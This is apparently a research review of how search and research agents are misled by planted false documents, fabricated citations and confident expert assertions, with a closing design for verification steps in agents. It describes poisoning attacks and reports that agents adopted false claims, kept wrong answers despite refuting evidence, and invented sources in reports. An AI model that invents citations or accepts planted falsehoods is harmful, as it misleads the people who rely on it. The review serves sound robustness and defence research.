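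In another run, the agent had to name a branch whose storage battery was online in June. It answered Brookmere, although it had already retrieved a register that listed Brookmere's battery as under maintenance.

The third run is the hardest to excuse. The agent had to name a supplier with three on-time deliveries in April. By its seventh search, it had records showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. Its ninth search returned the late delivery again. The agent still answered "Rook Machining", and it took nearly twice as many searches as it had needed without the summary.

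Nie and colleagues picked these runs to show different failures, so the runs do not indicate how common each failure is. Yang and colleagues give some idea of how often their smaller agents failed. With eight false copies in the collection, three of the agents deferred on 25 to 34 percent of the questions where they had retrieved the passage with the true answer, and on 70 to 85 percent where they had not. The copies also made that passage harder to retrieve. The agents retrieved it on 53 to 72 percent of questions with one false copy, but on only 20 to 31 percent with eight.

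Finding the evidence therefore seems to be the bigger problem for these agents. The comparison probably overstates how much finding it helps, though, because the questions on which an agent found the right passage may also have been easier in other ways.

### The chance of stopping too soon

An agent can be perfect without the summary and still usually wrong with it. Nie and colleagues prove this with a simple model. Suppose it takes *m* further searches to refute the summary, each of which uncovers the next necessary record. Before each search, an agent that has seen the summary stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. If it completes all *m* searches, it answers correctly. Without the summary it has no ready-made answer to stop with, so it always continues. The probability of a false answer in the noisy condition is then

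1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

If an agent has a 30 percent chance of stopping at each of three steps, it completes the check 34.3 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and adopts the false answer the other 65.7 percent. With five steps, it adopts the false answer 83.2 percent of the time. To keep that rate below 5 percent over three steps, the chance of stopping at each step would have to be under about 1.7 percent.

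A larger search allowance does not help an agent that has already stopped. It does not fully solve the problem even when some searches fail and the agent has to try again. If each search has only a probability *p* of uncovering the next record, an agent with no limit on its searches gets through a given step with probability

(1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*).

For *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, this is about 0.54. The agent gets through three such steps 15.6 percent of the time and gives the false answer the other 84.4 percent.

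Nie and colleagues did not measure *s* or *p* for any real model, and a real agent's chance of stopping would change with what it had read. In the model, an agent always uses a refutation once it has one, but the agent in the run with the late delivery did not.

Making an agent search more only partly helps. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to take at least three turns, it still deferred 55.5 percent of the time. An agent can use the extra searches to look up the false answer. It can also keep searching after it has the evidence it needs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave Nemotron, an open-weight Nvidia model, the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer.

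### What instructions to verify changed

Nie and colleagues then tried several ways of helping GPT-5.4. The false summary is present in every row of the table.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers out of 100 | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 12 | 84.0% |
| A general instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Guidance to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
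| A rule to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| A true report in place of one set of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records in the prompt, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was to make sure that the retrieved documents supported the answer, and to keep searching for confirmation. Most of the problem remained, probably in part because the false review does support the false answer. An agent could therefore check its documents exactly as instructed and still be wrong.

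The next two prompts did far better because they identified the kind of document to distrust. One warned that some documents might be high-level summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to follow the underlying records if they conflicted with a summary. The other told the agent not to base an answer on a single summary and required two independent records. The difference between 67 and 64 is too small to favor either prompt.

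Nie and colleagues present the results as a probe of what GPT-5.4 can do, not as a tested defense. They knew what the trap was when they wrote both prompts, whereas a developer would seldom know in advance what form the false document will take. The guidance also assumes that the records are right. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with internet standards, the errors were in the official status record, and a judge following this guidance would have relied on it.

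The result with the true report shows how much it matters that a claim is stated directly. Accuracy rose to 63 once the right answer was also available in a single sentence, even though the agent still had to choose between two reports.

With all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved every task without the summary and 91 with it. At least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched must be among those 91, so it could usually give the records more weight than the summary. Stopping early may not have caused all 59 errors, because supplying the records also spares the agent from choosing search terms and recognizing which results belong together.

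Instructions worked less well on weaker models. A defensive prompt did not reduce deference in the 7-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues tested, which went from 58.8 to 61.0 percent. Training reduced it to 28.9 percent. They first trained the model on examples of searches that continued past the false copies, then rewarded it for answers backed by the original passage and penalized wrong ones. With eight false copies, the trained model still answered only 16.7 percent of the questions correctly, up from 5.5 percent. Much of its improvement therefore came from avoiding one particular wrong answer.

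### The kind of source

Schuster and colleagues found that when two tables conflict, models favor the one attributed to a newspaper over the one attributed to a social media user. Nie and colleagues tested whether the apparent source also matters for research agents by presenting the same false claim in three forms. GPT-5.4's conditional deference was 54.3 percent for an anonymous forum post, 84.0 percent for the trade review and 82.7 percent for an official audit report.

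The forum post was also worded less confidently, which may partly explain its lower figure. The audit report did not appear in six of the 100 runs, so its effect may be slightly stronger than measured. The false claim did not need an official source to mislead the agent, since the anonymous post did so on more than half of the tasks the agent could solve.

Agents differ in how they respond to a source that looks bad. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) gave accurate text the web address and style of a disreputable site. Search-R1 apparently ignored the warning signs, answering 78 to 80 percent of questions correctly regardless of how trustworthy the pages looked. GPT-5-mini on its highest reasoning setting kept searching for better sources, and the share of runs in which it used up its searches rose from 32.0 to 62.7 percent.

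### When the false document arrives

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long reports, using 100 research questions. They ran two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. For every question, the researchers invented a false conclusion and generated documents to support it. For a chemistry question, these documents described a nonexistent feature of a simulation program. No report endorsed the false conclusion when the documents were absent, but 54.7 percent did when one was present.

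This rate is not directly comparable with conditional deference, because it covers all reports, while conditional deference covers only tasks the agent could otherwise solve. The evidence against the claim also differs. A delivery log contradicts the review of Orison, but an agent that doubts an invented feature may find only that nobody else mentions it.

Timing made a large difference. The false documents' conclusion was adopted in 40.5 percent of reports when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2 percent when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5 percent when Zhu and colleagues added them to the last results before the system wrote its report. An agent that sees false documents early can still find better sources as it continues its research. The last documents an agent reads may also have more influence on what it writes.

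These results seem to conflict with *DRNoise*, where the summary was available from the first search and GPT-5.4 still deferred to it about 80 percent of the time. The agents' designs may explain the difference. The *DRNoise* agent decides when it has an answer, so an early false claim can end its research. DeerFlow and WebThinker have to write a whole report, so they probably keep searching.

A general instruction to verify had a similar effect in both studies. On DeerFlow, it lowered adoption from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the model. When a second agent checked the finished report, adoption was 20–58 percent. That agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

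### Whether search rank matters

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets of thousands of articles and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. People who answered a small sample of the questions scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it.

GPT-5 made about as many tool calls per question with the false article (6.61) as without it (6.45), while GPT-5.4 in *DRNoise* cut its searches by more than a third. The most likely reason is that finding the true answer in *DRNoise* requires combining many records, so a direct claim saves a lot of work. In an artificial internet of ordinary articles, the true answer may be as easy to find on a page as the false one.

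Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too much on the top result, but their experiment cannot confirm this because they always put the false article first. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found almost no effect. Adoption was 66.2 percent with the false documents at the front of the list, 65.5 percent with them spread throughout and 64.5 percent with them at the back. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also found no significant effect of rank when they planted three pages in Gemini 3 Flash's search results.

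But *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a clear effect from the order of search results. The first page of results contained both a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. For nine models, the order changed how often they adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full, the effect was detectable in only one of ten.

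Rank therefore probably matters mainly when an agent must choose which results to open, and much less when it reads them all. Results for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than those in *DRNoise*, fit this explanation. When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of the trials in which it did not open the right document, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did.

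However, an agent may not open a page even if it ranks high. When Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the right answer at the top of the first results, their two agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt, instead of an uninformative one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for one agent and 22.4 for the other.

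## Do professional norms explain why robustness differs between fields?

GPT-5.4 adopted a false claim more often from an official audit report than from an anonymous forum post, and an auditor might well trust the audit report more too. Language models learn from court opinions, clinical guidelines and news reports, whose writers had to justify relying on their sources, so the models may have learned these professional norms. If so, a model might be harder to mislead in fields where writers check their sources most carefully.

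A difference in robustness between fields is weak evidence that professional norms are the cause, because one field's norms could explain either high or low robustness. Lawyers learn to check whether a case is still good law, which could make a model less likely to trust legal sources. They also learn to follow a binding text even when they disagree with it, which could make a model more likely to follow what a legal source says.

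The hypothesis makes sharper predictions about changes within a field. A model that had learned legal norms, such as which courts a judge must follow, would change its answer when only the court that issued an opinion changed. It would also respond to the date a statute lost its force. A model that had learned medical norms would give more weight to a large randomized trial than to a report on one patient. Either model might give some weight to the venue (the journal or court that published the source). A model that had learned only what citations look like would respond to their layout and ignore these differences.

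### Citations without documents

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests how a citation changes a model's response to a claim. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts based on 110,282 claims: 30,000 about law, 30,000 about medicine, 27,358 about science and 22,924 about general knowledge. The benchmark pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, which gives four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each. Each citation consists of an author, a venue and a year, and the model never sees the cited document.

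The study tested seven models, three on the full set and four on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct label for each claim to classify whether the response was a hallucination, which here includes denying a true claim.

Adding a citation of either kind raised every model's hallucination rate, averaged over true and false claims. Fabricated citations raised the rate even on true claims, by amounts ranging from 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Khurana and colleagues call true claims with fabricated citations the worst condition for every model, but Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

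Robustness differed greatly between fields. On general knowledge, Llama and Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged more than 77 percent of the true claims that had a fabricated citation. Error rates rose least on legal claims, where many of the increases were too small to be statistically significant.

Khurana and colleagues suggest that the format of legal citations, with their case names and abbreviated reporters, makes models respond more cautiously. They point out that models hallucinated more often on legal claims when the citation came from another field. DeepSeek hallucinated on 7.0 percent of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7 percent with one from another field. All seven models showed the same pattern, though for Claude Haiku the difference was at most about half a percentage point.

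They did not test the suggestion. The models may instead have reacted to a mismatch between source and claim, since a medical journal is odd support for a statement about contract law. A direct test would keep the legal source and change only its format, for example by replacing "494 F.2d 885" with "a 1974 decision of a federal appeals court".

Venue prestige made almost no difference. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and no model's hallucination rate varied by more than 3.7 points between tiers or moved steadily in one direction. This shows that the models didn't use a journal's fame as a shortcut, but they may still have learned the professions' actual rules. In law, the tiers came from a ranking of law journals, and no journal binds a judge, so a model that had learned legal norms might reasonably ignore a journal's rank. AuthorityBench does not compare a supreme court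 with a trial court. In medicine, GRADE does not give evidence a higher rating for appearing in a famous journal.

The small effect in law may also come from measuring it in percentage points, which can make an effect look small when the baseline error rate is low. Suppose a citation triples the odds of an error in two fields. An error rate that starts at 50 percent would rise to 75, a gain of 25 points, while one that starts at 5 percent would rise to 13.6, a gain of 8.6 points. The second field would look about three times as robust, although the citation tripled the odds in both. The researchers attribute the small effect in law partly to low baselines "that constrain upward movement", but a low error rate leaves more room to rise.

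The prompts also differed by field, with one set of 20 templates for legal and general-knowledge claims and another for scientific and medical claims. How a template presented the citation changed hallucination rates by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model, so the templates could account for some of the gap between law and medicine.

The judge is a smaller worry. Two researchers labeled a sample of 1,500 outputs by hand, and the check showed good agreement (kappa = 0.83). However, they specialized in language processing, so they may have missed errors that a lawyer or doctor would catch. Some cautious answers are also hard to label. If a model replies that it can't find the cited paper and therefore can't confirm a true claim, it is right about the paper, but the judge may still count the reply as a denial.

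The results for real citations on general-knowledge claims are unusable in this comparison. Those claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic citations, so Khurana and colleagues attached real but unrelated publications from the other three fields. This doesn't affect the rates above 77 percent, which come from fabricated citations.

### Altered laws and altered medical passages

*Sycophants in the Courtroom*, by Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), suggests that models are less robust in law than in medicine. They built LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one affects the other. It covers seven kinds of relation, such as repealing an act or extending its validity, with 161 questions on each. For medicine they used MedQA, a set of exam questions. Seven models answered the questions with no texts, with correct texts and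 with texts that another model had altered to suggest a particular wrong answer.

One legal question concerns a 1983 regulation that repealed an earlier one on catches of saithe, a relative of cod. Herring stayed under a separate regulation. The altered version adds "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause that applies the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions somewhere less noticeable. Anyone who trusted the altered version would conclude that the new regulation covered both fish.

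The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so scores below that show that the altered texts led the models to wrong answers.

| Model | Law, no texts | Law, misleading texts | Medicine, no texts | Medicine, misleading texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
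| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

Molfetta and colleagues base much of their case on a citation sycophancy index. If *G* is a model's accuracy with the correct texts and *C* its accuracy with the misleading ones, then

index = 1 − (*G* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *C*).

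They interpret a lower value as greater deference to misleading texts. With the correct texts, GPT-OSS 120B answered 92.5 percent of the legal questions and 86.4 percent of the medical ones correctly. Its index is 8.7 percent in law, or (1 − 0.925) / (1 − 0.134), and 30.1 percent in medicine, or (1 − 0.864) / (1 − 0.548).

In its shorter form, the formula divides the error rate with correct texts by the error rate with misleading ones. A model that makes better use of correct texts therefore gets a worse score, even if misleading texts affect it no more than before. If GPT-OSS 120B had got only 70 percent of the legal questions right with the correct texts, its legal score would have been 34.6, better than its score in medicine. Llama has the best legal score, 46.9, partly because it got only 68.0 percent right with the correct texts.

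A related measure, the parametric override index, replaces *G* with the model's accuracy when it has no texts. Lower values are again worse, and they are supposed to show that misleading texts have displaced what the model knew. By this measure GPT-OSS 120B scores 43.2 in law and 35.2 in medicine, so medicine now looks more fragile. The same is true of all seven models. But this index has the same weakness, because the models knew more of the medical answers to begin with, which lowers the score. (The study's two other indices measure how much correct texts help and how far a model relies on clues in the answer options.)

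The accuracies are easier to interpret. With misleading texts, the four smallest models scored lower in medicine than in law, while the other three scored lower in law. Accuracy without texts also differed, so it helps to look at the share of it that each model kept. GPT-OSS 120B kept 21 percent in law and 65 percent in medicine, Llama kept 68 percent in law and 19 percent in medicine, and Gemini kept about a fifth in both. The finding that law is more fragile therefore depends mostly on two models from one family, and the smaller models show the opposite pattern.

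The two tests were not closely matched, either. The legal prompt told models to analyze how one text affects the other and to stay alert to misleading details. The medical prompt put more emphasis on the possibility that the passages were incomplete, partly incorrect or irrelevant, which makes it easier for a model to ignore them. The altered legal texts kept more of the original vocabulary than the medical ones (an overlap of 0.89 against 0.82, where 1 means the same words), but their word order changed more (a sequence similarity of 0.68 against 0.76).

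The tasks also differ more fundamentally, because what a regulation covers depends on its wording. A lawyer who received the altered fishing regulation and couldn't look up the official version would probably get the question wrong too. But a doctor who reads an altered medical passage can still notice that it conflicts with what is known about the body.

The repeal questions come closest to testing a professional norm. With the correct texts, GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered 88.8 percent of the questions about explicit repeals and 92.5 percent of those about implicit ones, so it could apply a repeal when the documents set one out. With the misleading texts, it scored 8.7 and 9.3 percent. These low scores don't show that it lacked the norm, because the alterations could change the dates and clauses that decide which law applies, and even a model that had learned the norm perfectly might then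 answer incorrectly.

### False premises and confident experts

A falsehood can also come from the user rather than a document. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 prompts, 200 about health and 100 each about finance and law. Each prompt begins with "As we know", followed by a false statement and a question. A model passes if GPT-5-mini judges that a reader could tell from the answer that the statement is false.

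On average, the six models passed on 81.7 percent of the finance prompts, 73.0 percent of the law prompts and 72.1 percent of the health prompts. Some of the failures were empty answers or copies of the prompt. The researchers then removed every question on which any model had given such an answer. On the remaining 225, the average was 84.6 percent for health and 82.5 percent for law. Because the order of law and health depends on whether those questions are included, the benchmark is not good evidence that either field is more robust. GPT-5, which gave no invalid answers, did best on law, at 93 percent.

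The test also measures whether a model corrects a false claim it wasn't asked about. One prompt contains the false claim that police may demand identification from anyone at any time without reason, followed by a question about who authorizes a search warrant. A model can answer the question correctly without mentioning the claim, and the instructions called for only essential information. Five of the six models did not correct the claim.

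In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added a statement attributed to an expert, such as "an experienced physician", who was confident that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate is the percentage of questions on which the model then gave that option.

The table combines three legal subjects and three medical ones, weighted by the number of questions.

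| Field | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 270 | 6.7 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| Medicine | 334 | 3.0 | 69.8 | 91.3 |
| Global facts | 100 | 9.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Elementary mathematics | 100 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 97.0 |

All three models followed the false expert more often in law than in medicine, and so did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the other two models with published results by field. The difference is small for GPT-5, which followed the expert on 18 legal questions and 10 medical ones. Celebi and colleagues say that follow rates exceeded 85 percent across all models in several fields, but those figures match only GPT-4's results, and GPT-5's rates were much lower.

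The choice of model mattered much more than the field. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 84 points on law, while the largest gap between law and medicine for any of the five models is 21 points.

### Clinical notes and social media posts

The best way to test the effect of a document's appearance is to put the same falsehood in different kinds of document. Mahmud Omar and colleagues came close to this in a medical study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested 20 models, which accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Particle News' summary, *lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically*, puts the rates at about 46 and 9 percent.

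The summary describes the misinformation as the same in both cases, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes and took other falsehoods from online discussions. People have often rebutted popular online myths in public, where a model could learn the rebuttal, but nobody has rebutted advice that a researcher invented for one patient's notes. The gap between 46 and 9 percent may therefore come from differences in the claims as well as in the documents.

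In another part of the study, the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a fallacious argument, each using a different logical fallacy. Most fallacies made models less likely to accept the falsehood, but *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it. This is better evidence that authoritative framing matters in medicine, because only the argument around the claim changed.

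### Testing five explanations

The four comparisons of law and medicine do not agree.

| Where the falsehood appeared | Law compared with medicine |
|---|---|
| In a fabricated citation | Law less affected |
| In altered texts | Law less affected in four models, more affected in three |
| In the premise of a question | About equal |
| In an expert's assertion | Law more affected |

#### Learned norms

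If models had learned a general habit of checking legal sources, they should be more robust in law than in other fields on most of these tests, but they are not. Their responses to the expert's assertions are particularly hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A judge wants to see the statute or the decision and gives a lawyer's bare assurance no authority, yet GPT-4 accepted the lawyer's false assertions on nine questions in ten.

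The hypothesis has little support so far, but its more precise predictions have barely been tested. None of these studies changed only the court that issued a decision. The repeal questions show that a model can apply the rule when the texts state it, but they don't test whether it would question a doubtful text. The evidence on study quality is discouraging, since the open-weight models that Tayebi Arasteh tested did no better than chance at stating evidence grades. However, stating a grade is different from giving a better study more weight.

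#### Recognition of format

In AuthorityBench, putting the source first, as in "According to...", was one of the two riskiest citation formats for five of the seven models, and giving only a name and year was the safest for six. The claims and types of source were balanced across formats, so the models must have been responding partly to presentation.

Differences between fields are harder to explain by professional norms. Legal citations seemed to make models more careful, while discharge notes apparently made them less careful, even though both are formal professional documents. A supporter of the explanation could reply that models have learned to respond differently to each format, but would then need to specify in advance which formats make models more careful and which make them less so.

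#### Baseline accuracy

Models may defer more in fields they know less about, but this doesn't explain all of the results in *PARROT*. GPT-4 initially answered only about 57 percent of the global facts questions correctly, and it then followed nearly every false assertion. On international law, it answered about 85 percent of the questions correctly when asked neutrally, yet it still followed the false expert 94 percent of the time.

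The results with altered texts also don't follow baseline accuracy. Without texts, all seven models did better on the medical questions than on the legal ones. With altered texts, four of them lost more accuracy on the medical questions and ended up doing worse on those than on the legal ones. Baseline accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models either. In *PARROT*, DeepSeek-chat was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, at 81 percent against 65, but followed the false expert more than twice as often.

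#### Prior knowledge of the claim

A field's average hides large differences between its claims. A model may know a lot of law and still have learned a particular legal myth. In AdversaRiskQA, models scored 70 percent on basic legal questions and 76 percent on advanced ones. In health and finance, they did better on the basic questions. The researchers suggest that common legal myths in the training data may have caused the lower score on basic legal questions. This is plausible because laypeople write most about basic questions, but the evidence is limited, with only 50 questions in each group.

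Other work suggests that training data affects robustness. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined three older models with public training data and found that they seemed more likely to repeat an unsupported medical claim when more of the training documents about that claim endorsed it. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that models resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19 questions than on other health questions. Years of public fact-checking about the pandemic could explain the difference, but the thesis did not isolate the cause.

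However, models can give in to pressure even when they know the right answer. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models complied with requests for false medical information even when they had the knowledge to spot the error. In *PARROT*, GPT-4 answered 939 questions correctly at first, then switched to the expert's wrong answer on 698 of them. GPT-5 switched on only 7 of the 1,201 questions it had first answered correctly. Some of the correct first answers will have been lucky guesses, but guessing can't account for a difference that large. How a model responds to pressure most likely also depends on how its developers trained it.

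#### How the false material was made

This explanation accounts best for the disagreement between the studies. An altered regulation contains a complete argument for the wrong answer and may be missing the clause that would refute it, while a fabricated citation contains a name, a venue and a year but no argument. A field can therefore look robust against one and fragile against the other.

The Waterloo thesis found that documents written from scratch to mislead did consistently more damage than harmful documents that people had published. Some of the invented documents reduced accuracy almost to zero. If one field's test used purpose-built falsehoods and another's used ordinary errors, the first field would look more fragile regardless of what the models had learned about it. The discharge notes and online myths in Omar's study may differ in this way.

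Test construction cannot fully explain why robustness differs between fields, because each benchmark used the same false material for all its models. GPT-OSS 120B and Llama read the same altered texts but had opposite weaknesses. A test's construction can favor one field, but something about the models must determine the size of the difference and, in this case, even its direction.

### An experiment that could separate them

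To find out which explanations are right, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time. They could first ask a model each legal and medical question ten times without documents, then pair each legal question with a medical one that the model answers correctly equally often. That would remove differences in baseline accuracy. A second set of questions, about invented statutes and drugs, would remove prior knowledge of the claims.

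For each question, the researchers would write two documents that support different answers, A and B. They would use one procedure for both fields and match the documents for length, confidence and the amount of evidence. Then they would swap the documents' professional status. Suppose a federal court in Los Angeles has to decide the legal question. In one version, the Ninth Circuit, which binds that court, issued the document that supports A and a trial court in Boston issued the one that supports B. In the other version, the courts trade places. For a medical question, the swap would be between a large randomized trial and a report on one patient. The effect of the norm is

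P(answer A, when A has the stronger source) − P(answer A, when B has the stronger source).

If the model chooses A in 80 percent of the first versions and 30 percent of the second, the effect of status is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores status would show an effect of about zero. The researchers could measure the effect of format the same way, by swapping the layout and keeping the status the same.

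The most revealing cases would present the more authoritative source in the less impressive format. A plain paragraph could accurately describe the binding Ninth Circuit decision, while the Boston ruling appeared in full, with numbered headings and dozens of citations. Similarly, the model could be given three plain sentences about a large trial and a polished journal article about one patient. A model that had learned the norms would usually follow the plain text, while one that recognized only the format would follow the more impressive document.

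| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Learned norms | Answers change when the court, repeal date or study design changes |
| Recognition of format | Answers change with the layout, even when status stays the same |
| Baseline accuracy | The gap between fields closes once the questions are equally hard for the model |
| Prior knowledge | Models resist falsehoods about familiar claims better than falsehoods about invented subjects |
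| How the false material was made | The gap closes once one procedure produces all the documents |

More than one of these could be true. Some trials should also supply a single, correct document, to catch models that ignore every source. The experiment would have to be larger than some existing ones. Researchers need about 390 questions in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference when scores are near 50 percent, and AdversaRiskQA has 100 on law.

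Even a large effect of status would not show where the model learned it. A model can learn that trial courts must follow appeals courts from a single textbook sentence, without seeing how lawyers check their sources. To test where the effect comes from, researchers could train two small models on the same amount of text, one with court opinions and one without, and give both the same written rules about which courts bind which. If only the model trained on opinions gave the binding court more weight, it probably learned to do so from the profession's writing.

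## Which checking practices can be built into an AI agent

An agent can run some of a profession's checks even if its model hasn't learned the profession's norms. For example, a program can look up a case number or a retraction notice every time, however the source is worded. Other checks depend on careful reading, and some work only because the person doing them faces consequences for mistakes.

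| | Law | Medicine | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they rate | How later decisions treated a case | The certainty of all the evidence on one outcome | A single public claim |
| Who maintains the rating | Editors at the citator companies | Review teams and guideline panels | The organization that published the fact check |
| What silence means | Editors have recorded no negative treatment, though they may have missed some | Nobody has graded the evidence, which may be strong or weak | Nobody has published a check, and the claim may be true or false |
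| How the rating changes | Editors add new decisions as courts issue them | A team repeats the review, sometimes years later | The organization corrects its article if someone finds a mistake |
| Who pays for an error | The client, and the lawyer through fines, discipline or malpractice claims | Mostly the patient | The people it misled, and the publisher through its reputation |

The row on silence matters most for software. A case with no warning in a citator is somewhat safer to cite, because editors have looked for problems with it. But fact-checkers examine only a few claims, so the lack of a fact check doesn't make a politician's claim any safer to cite. A program therefore needs to interpret an empty result according to which record it consulted.

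### What a program can look up

Most checks on whether a source or quotation exists are lookups. A program can confirm that a DOI and a title belong to the same paper, that quoted words appear on the cited page, and that a register listed no replacement for a source on a given date. It can also recalculate a meta-analysis once someone has extracted the trials' results.

Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, built such a lookup into a search system for investigative journalists. The system gives each passage a key computed from its text, and the model has to attach a key to every claim, so a program can detect a citation to a passage that doesn't exist. On a collection about AI and the environment, 10 percent of Gemma 3 12B's citations had invalid keys, while Qwen 3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had none. But valid keys did not make GPT-OSS's reports reliable. It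 also invented the most, often describing documents and facts that its searches had not returned.

Some checks take judgment, such as deciding whether a passage supports a claim, labeling how a later case treated an earlier one, assessing a trial's risk of bias, or recognizing that two reworded articles share an origin. A model can make these judgments quickly but will sometimes get them wrong. The program should therefore store each one as the model's opinion, next to the passage it concerns, and keep it separate from the results of lookups.

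Other practices depend on liability and on opponents who have a reason to look for mistakes. In a suit against the insurer State Farm, lawyers for a former Los Angeles homeowner found cases that AI had invented, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). Brinsa's blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that the nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI had mistakenly believed that the platform drew on her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations.

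A judge fined a State Farm attorney one cent less than the amount that would have required notifying the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Other judges have been harsher. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who removed a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

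A court can't discipline a language model, so the penalty falls on the person who relied on it, and that person needs to know which checks the software ran. A line in the output reading "citation check: not run" might have prevented the State Farm filings.

### A procedure in seven steps

An agent could combine lookups and judgments in the following order. The experiments described so far support individual steps, not the whole sequence.

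1. Resolve the identifier. Look up the DOI, case citation or web address, and confirm that the title, authors and date found there match the ones cited.
2. Compare the claim with the passage. Run a text search for any quoted words, then have a model judge whether the passage supports this particular claim.
3. Query the status record for the relevant date. For current advice that is today, and for a dispute over an old contract it may be the day the parties signed. Do the same for the sources on which the document itself relies.
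4. Grade the body of evidence, one outcome at a time.
5. Count independent origins. Trace each source to where its information came from, and count sources with the same origin once.
6. Decide whether to stop. Work out what evidence could change the answer, and look for it before finishing.
7. Log the reasons, including each query, its date, its result and whether a program, a model or a person made the decision.

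The third step needs more than two possible answers.

| Answer | What the lookup found | What the agent may write |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or replaced | An entry with a date on or before the relevant one | The document no longer stood on that date |
| In force | Confirmation from the issuer or from a register known to be complete | The document stood on that date |
| No change recorded | An entry for the document, with no change listed | The register listed no change when the agent searched it |
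| No record found | No entry for the document | Its status is unknown |

The last two are easy to confuse in software. A search of a retraction database returns an empty list if the paper hasn't been retracted, but also if the agent mistyped the identifier or the database doesn't cover the journal. To tell these cases apart, the program must first confirm that the database covers the paper. Models can report an empty search when the system requires it. In Hagar's tests, Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably flagged queries that returned no relevant documents.

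More accurate wording did little to help Shah's model judges, so a program should check that what a draft says about a document's status matches the lookup result. It can reject any draft that calls a document current unless the lookup returned "in force".

The program should also partly control when the agent stops, because agents tend to finish once they have read a sentence that answers the question. The program could keep a list of open checks and block a final answer until each one has a result or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the answer would have to name the checks that remain open.

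### A retracted trial inside a meta-analysis

Suppose a patient asks in December 2026 whether calrovan, an invented drug, keeps kidney stones from coming back. The agent finds a 2021 meta-analysis of three randomized trials, a hospital's web page and a news article, all of which favor the drug.

The meta-analysis passes the first check because its DOI leads to the right title. It passes the second because it reports that calrovan lowered the risk of another stone by 22 percent. The news article fails because its claim that calrovan "prevents kidney stones" is stronger than the finding in the study it cites.

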